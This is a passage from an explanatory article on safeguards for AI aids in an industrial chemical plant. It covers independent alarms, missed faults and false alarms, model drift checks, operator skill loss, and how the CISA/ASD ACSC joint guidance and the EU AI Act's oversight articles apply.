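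Protection against missed faults has to work without the AI. For the reactor, that means an ordinary high-temperature alarm and a trip system, both with their own thermometers. An alarm set at 190 °C would sound 6 minutes 40 seconds before the reactor reached 200 °C, only 80 seconds later than the AI's warning. A year in which the AI always warned first is not a good reason to remove this alarm, because the AI could still miss a later fault.

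The AI's record with operators can improve while it misses more faults. In this invented year, the plant has ten real upsets and the AI makes a prediction every ten minutes:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real upsets detected | 9 | 6 |
| Real upsets missed | 1 | 4 |
| False warnings | 53 | 5 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 15% | 55% |

Operators would probably prefer the strict setting, because they see every false alarm but may never learn that the AI missed an upset. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to know the expected rates of both kinds of error, and to compare the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. The sensitive setting has a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, but real upsets are so rare that most of its warnings are false.

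An engineer can count the AI's misses by checking whether it gave a warning before each trip, process alarm and unplanned repair. For visual inspection, a second inspector can re-examine a random sample of the parts that the AI passed, without seeing its verdict. If none of n sampled parts is defective, the plant can be about 95% confident that the defect rate among passed parts is below 3/n. For a sample of 300, this limit is about 1%, which may be too high for a safety-critical part.

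### When the plant has changed

A model learns how the plant behaved when engineers collected the training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "model drift" to mean the loss of accuracy that occurs when new data no longer resemble the training data. They note that changes to a production process can also affect performance.

Deposits can build up inside the reactor's cooling jacket, so that the same coolant flow removes less heat. The AI learned that a normal flow keeps the reactor cool, so it still predicts a low risk, and the software still gives "coolant flow normal" as the explanation. This explanation matches the computation, as it did when the jacket was clean, but it doesn't show that the relationship between flow and cooling has changed.

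Three kinds of check can detect drift, and each has a blind spot:

| Check | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current readings with the training data | Raw material arriving at 40 °C when the training data stop at 30 °C | Deposits in the jacket, while every reading stays in its usual range |
| Outputs | Current predictions with past predictions | A sudden jump to five trip warnings a day | Predictions that stay steady but are now wrong |
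| Outcomes | Predictions with what happened next | Forecasts that are consistently too low | A drifting thermometer that supplies both the forecast and the outcome |

Input checks should cover combinations of readings as well as individual readings. A high feed rate and a low coolant flow may each be common in the training data but never occur together.

For a predictive maintenance system, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest checking the output with statistical process control, which looks for outliers in the predicted downtime. They also recommend regular validation and performance indicators, but a specification based only on their outlier example could miss the deposits in the cooling jacket.

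An outcome check would be better at finding them. Say the software forecasts the temperature eight minutes ahead, and while the model is new its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The deposits then make the reactor 0.8 °C hotter than forecast. Single errors would almost never fall outside limits of ±3 °C, the usual three standard deviations. The limits for an average of 25 errors are much tighter:

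±3 × 1/√25 = ±0.6 °C

If the errors are independent, that average would cross the limit about 84% of the time with a lasting error of 0.8 °C. But in a slow process, forecasts made close together tend to be wrong in the same way, so the plant should leave more time between the forecasts it compares.

This method suits temperature forecasts because the software can check every one. It is less suited to trip warnings because they are rare and, after a feed cut, it can be impossible to tell whether a warning was right.

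A plant also needs to decide in advance what to do when a check fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend returning to a system without AI when outputs fall below set performance or safety thresholds. They also recommend validating models in simulated environments before deployment. Retrained models should be validated this way too, since retraining can introduce new errors while correcting old ones. When the plant plans to change its catalyst, an instrument or a controller setting, the change form can include a question about whether an AI model depends on it, so planned changes don't need to be detected statistically.

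The operator needs to hear about drift in plain terms. A warning such as "Raw material is hotter than anything in the AI's training data" would be a better reason for caution than a list of contribution scores, which could look normal despite the drift.

### When operators rarely act without the AI

Returning to manual control works only if operators can still diagnose and handle an upset themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators may lose these skills, but they cite no study that measured the loss.

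The experiments most similar to control-room work also don't show whether operators lose skill when they use AI. The formaldehyde-plant study involved newcomers with little skill to lose, and Jamieson and Skraaning tested how expert nuclear operators perform with automation. Measuring skill loss would require testing the same people before and after months of using the AI.

Crews will probably still lose some skill at diagnosis. If a plant has ten upsets a year and five shift crews, each crew gets to practise diagnosis on about two. Once the AI is installed, it may supply the diagnosis while the crew carries out the actions, leaving the crew with the least practice at the part of the job that needs the most judgement.

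Explanations might partly offset this, because an operator who reads good reasons for each diagnosis could learn to tell the faults apart. That seems most likely for new staff. However, following an explanation is easier than working out the cause from forty trends and a list of alarms, which the operator will have to do when the AI is unavailable.

A plant could find out by testing operators in a simulator with the AI switched off, once before installation and again a year later. These are invented results for the share of faults diagnosed correctly:

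| Group | Before | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Uses the AI on every shift | 80% | 66% |
| Uses the AI and practises without it each month | 80% | 77% |

In this example, using the AI lowers scores by 14 points, and monthly practice recovers 11 of them. The group without the AI shows whether scores would have changed anyway, for instance because people remembered the test. If a real plant found no drop in the second group, its operators could practise less often.

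Practice without the AI has to include upsets. Operators learn very little from switching it off during a quiet night shift, because ordinary automation makes most of the adjustments. They also need training in which the AI stays on and gives wrong advice, since rejecting a bad diagnosis and producing a good one are different skills. For slow problems, operators can get some practice during normal work by recording a suspected cause before they see the AI's.

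### What the joint guidance asks for

The voluntary December 2025 guidance gives firmer advice on safeguards than on explanations. Under it, owners should be able to return any process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual control. Their existing safety and incident procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They should also limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

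The guidance asks owners to explore explainable AI where possible, but doesn't present it as a substitute for the safeguards. It also recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that let the plant control when certain AI features are on or off.

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This leaves open whether a model may advise an operator who then decides. The answer should depend on whether the operator has time to check the advice. If a language model recommends keeping the reactor running and the operator has ten seconds and no independent reading, the model has in effect made the decision. The same model could reasonably help an engineer search old maintenance records the next day.

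### What the EU AI Act asks for, and when

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for industrial AI cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, and those requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates:

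| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under the laws in Annex I, or AI systems that are themselves such products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

AI in machinery now comes mainly under the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add matching requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

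Many operator aids may never count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page limits the critical infrastructure category to safety components in the management of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway". Chemical reactors aren't on the list, so a decision aid for one would have to qualify another way, for example as a safety component of a product covered by Annex I.

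Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The first test excludes AI that only assists users, optimises performance or performs quality control unrelated to safety. The company that supplies the AI (the provider) states its intended purpose, and so has a reason to describe an aid as "user assistance". Boeing faced a similar incentive because, according to its meeting minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training. A buyer should therefore ask what would happen if the aid failed, however the supplier describes it.

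The date of purchase also matters. If a supplier has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A plant that buys in 2027 can ask for the protections in those requirements to be included in its contract.

For systems that do qualify, the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires enough transparency for the deployer, the organisation using the AI, to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and the maintenance the system needs. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier could meet many of these requirements with a good manual, without showing operators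 a reason for each warning on screen.

The next article concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard or override it
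- stop the system in a safe state

Explanations may help with the first three, but the article doesn't require any particular type. Awareness of over-reliance may not help much by itself, since general reminders to be careful didn't help in the uninhabited-vehicle task. A stop button also needs a plan for what happens after the AI stops. Stopping a decision aid leaves the plant running as before, but stopping an AI that controls a valve could leave the valve in a dangerous position unless another controller takes over.

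*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, accuracy and robustness, are applied. A supplier therefore can't substitute an attentive operator for a reliable system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to faults within the system and in its surroundings, and redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, "may" achieve this. Guidance on this article from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has separate sections on backup plans and on the degradation of systems that continue to learn.

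The table shows how the two texts deal with the four failures:

| Failure | Joint guidance (voluntary) | Articles 13 to 15 (high-risk systems only) | What the plant still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | Validate AI output with alternative sensors | Resilience to faults, with redundancy as one option | Which measurements are truly independent |
| Missed fault | Know the expected rates of error | Stated accuracy; overseers able to detect anomalies | Which alarms and trips must work without the AI |
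| Drift | Monitoring, validation and thresholds for leaving AI | Consistent performance over the system's life; instructions on maintenance | Which inputs and outcomes to check, and how often |
| Skill loss | Maintain operators' competence alongside the AI | No requirement to practise without the AI | How often each crew practises, and how to test it |

The 2026 amendments softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. An operator could learn a great deal about AI and still be out of practice at bringing an overheating reactor under control.
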